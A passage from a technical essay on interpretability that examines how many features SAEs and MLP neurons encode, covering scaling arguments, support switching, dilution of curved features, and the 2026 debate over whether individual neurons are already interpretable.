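A feature that traces a curved shape can take up many latents, because each additional one lets the SAE cover the shape more finely. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this prevents an SAE from finding rarer features. They assume that the probability of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. With $N$ latents in total, the SAE should minimise

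$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

At the best allocation, one more latent would help every feature equally, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, most new latents go to common features, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times as large yields only about five times as many features.

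Neither exponent is known for real networks. SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions had a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and a single sphere could use at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction. A ring that also varies in size would take about four latents, however large the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues consider such variation more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the harmful scenario.

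To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each was active. Frequency fell as rank to the power $-0.74$ in one SAE and $-0.57$ in the other, which they interpret as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would give an $\alpha$ of about $-0.3$ and $-0.4$. Both values are below any positive $\beta$, which would place both SAEs in the harmless case. Either way, the estimate is weak, because the slope would also be flatter if the SAEs split common features into many rarer latents.

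If more than about 25 latent directions were evenly spaced around a ring, neighbouring directions would have a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour that close in some Gemma Scope SAEs, so these SAEs do not seem to devote large numbers of latents to single rings. The test could miss higher-dimensional shapes, because thousands of directions fit on a sphere in eight dimensions without being that close together.

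### Fewer active latents than local dimensions

A low L0 can also force an SAE to use extra latents. Suppose the data near a point vary in $m$ directions and the SAE can use only $K < m$ latents per input. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is accurate, the SAE cannot use the same latents throughout the area around that point. They call the change from one set of active latents to another support switching.

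The proof is by contradiction. If the same set $S$ of $K$ latents were active throughout the area, every reconstruction would have the form

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_{j \in S} z_j v_j.$$

As the values $z_j$ vary, these points fill a flat piece with at most $K$ dimensions. The data vary in more directions than that, so the reconstruction must miss some of the variation, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate.

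The switches must be closer together when the reconstruction is more accurate, but only a perfect reconstruction requires switching at arbitrarily short distances. If the data fill a disc of radius $r$ evenly, a single latent leaves a mean squared error of at least $r^2/4$. An SAE allowed a mean squared error of 0.01 could therefore keep the same latent across a disc of radius 0.2.

The main text of the paper states the result for $K \le m$, but the appendix states and proves it only for $K < m$. The difference matters because SAEs are designed for the case $K = m$. If two features are active, their values vary freely, and the SAE has a latent along each feature's direction, then $K = m = 2$, and the same two latents reconstruct every nearby point exactly.

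This exception requires a flat patch of data whose plane passes through the SAE's constant vector $c$. If the plane misses $c$, the SAE needs at least $m + 1$ active latents to keep the same set across the patch. If the patch is curved, no $m$-dimensional plane contains it, so an SAE with $K = m$ must switch latents once the reconstruction is accurate enough.

An SAE may still switch between sets of latents when its budget exceeds the local dimension. A ring has local dimension 1, but two latents that cannot go negative can cover less than half of a ring centred on $c$. An SAE with a budget of 2 must therefore use different pairs of latents in different parts of the ring.

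When $K$ is less than $m$, the SAE's L0 is lower than the local dimension, and its dictionary size is too high because it needs extra latents to cover the same features. For example, two directions span a plane, but an SAE that uses one latent at a time needs many latents at different angles to cover the plane accurately.

Lubana and colleagues argue that this happens in language models late in a text, but their global estimates do not show that more features are active on later tokens. Unlike TopK SAEs, the other common types can also use more latents on those tokens if that lowers their loss.

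### More active latents than local dimensions

L0 can also exceed the local dimension, even in an SAE that represents the data well. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved shape such as a ring:

- In capture, one small group of latents reconstructs the whole shape, with no more latents than the shape's flat subspace has dimensions.
- In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the shape, with little overlap.
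- In dilution, several latents with overlapping ranges are active at each point, and the whole group is much larger than necessary.

The test used artificial data built from 48 shapes, six each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled sheets, helices, discs and line segments. Each shape had a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space, and each input was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. TopK SAEs with 512 latents were trained on these inputs, with budgets from 3 to 25 active latents per input.

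We can calculate the expected counts from the dimensions of the shapes. A sphere's surface, for example, has two local dimensions and spans three. An average input has four active shapes, which have 6.5 local dimensions in total and span 10.5. All 48 shapes together span 126 of the 128 dimensions. The rank of the data without noise would therefore equal the number of encoded directions, while the dictionary is four times too large.

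Bhalla and colleagues found shattering at low budgets, capture at intermediate ones and dilution at high ones. The best budget was about 4 when they measured how well a small group of latents reconstructs each shape, but 8 to 16 when they grouped latents by which ones were active together and checked how clearly the groups matched the true shapes.

The higher range is easier to explain because it includes 10.5, the average number of directions an input needs. A budget of 4 allows only one active latent per shape on average and is below the local dimension of 6.5, so an accurate SAE would have to switch latents. If 10.5 is the right target, even the best L0 exceeds the local dimension, because a curved feature needs more directions than it has local dimensions.

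Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as age, temperature or the year. They added latents in order of how much of the remaining variance their directions explained. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than the shape needs dimensions, so they concluded that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents that were active once every ten years, for a particular last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of the temperature curve.

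Dilution explains only part of the gap between L0 and local dimension in these tests. The prompts about age all had the form "They are 37 years old", with only the number varying, so their activations lie near a one-dimensional curve. A TopK SAE with k = 64 still uses 64 latents on each prompt, because it must also reconstruct what the prompts have in common, which adds to L0 but not to the local dimension.

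Lubana and colleagues report a more extreme gap in a modified SAE for Gemma-2-2B that divides each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. The code for the predictable part had an effective rank (another soft count of linear dimensions) of only 20 to 30, but its L0 was about a hundred times that rank. The method does not require this part to be sparse, so ordinary SAEs should have a smaller gap, but the result shows that L0 can far exceed even a global dimension.

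If several latents represent one shape, counting groups of latents may be closer to counting features than counting individual latents is. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was active, then fitted a model of how strongly each pair tends to be active together or to exclude each other, given all the other latents. In Llama, the resulting groups included ones for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

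They do not report a total number of groups, and they consider the method unreliable while SAEs remain in the dilution regime. The total would probably also depend on the SAE, because latents that respond to several shapes blur the boundaries between groups.

### Counting neurons instead

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic challenged this view.

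The neurons in this debate are the hidden units of a language model's MLP blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer, and the SAEs in the table for Llama-3.1-8B describe it rather than the neurons.

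Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable after all. A neuron can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. In preliminary tests on Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these positive and negative halves had one main role, and about 7% had two related roles. Cammarata says the exact numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one role.

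On this account, responses that seem unrelated often have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Changing the image network's architecture also made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without making the network larger or changing its training data.

If the positive and negative halves of each neuron's activation range each represent one feature, an MLP layer has at most about two features per neuron. The global linear dimension of its activations would then be at least half the number of features, provided all the neurons vary independently. Under superposition, by contrast, the number of features can be many times larger than any measure of the activations' dimension.

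The account also implies that the number of features depends on the network's size. Cammarata found that a small network has neurons for broad concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles how a larger SAE splits its latents, so there may be no fixed number of car features to find.

Even if every neuron represented only one feature, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and they all add vectors to a residual stream of width 4,096. These vectors must overlap unless most of the neurons duplicate one another. Conversely, neurons that represent several features do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features with perpendicular directions will activate the same neurons if those directions do not line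 up with the neurons' axes.

**Triggers and outputs.** Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the Gospel of John. Both times, it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron has at least two features if we count what activates it, but only one if we count what it adds to the output.

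They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This rate describes single inputs, so a low value alone would not show that each neuron has few features in total. Suppose a neuron responds to 20 unrelated features, each active independently on 0.05% of tokens. When one is active, the chance that another is also active is only about 1%.

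The result is more informative because a neuron's output vector is fixed. If a neuron served 20 unrelated features, its vector would probably contain a little of each, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted parts. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors themselves and rarely found such mixtures. This is evidence that each neuron has few output concepts, but we cannot multiply the number per neuron by the number of neurons to get the total number of concepts, because many neurons may contribute the same one.

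**How many neurons are active.** *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

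inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this came from a single model and did not count the neurons that process every token. Counting them raises the share that remains from about 8% to 18%. The reply then measured how many neurons 23 models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. As models in the Gemma 3 family get larger, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with an L0 of 64 to 256 for most of the SAEs above.

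These numbers are not local dimensions. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations from the residual stream, and this step cannot raise the local dimension. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the local dimension of the 14,336 neurons in a layer is at most 4,096, however many of them are active. Their global linear dimension could still be as high as 14,336.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons process only the tokens that the model sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet repeated this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

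In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability should help predict problematic behaviour before anyone has seen it. For that purpose, a neuron's rare roles matter as well as its main one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a role related to tornadoes. A small sample of texts could easily miss such a role, so the number of roles observed per neuron may be too low.
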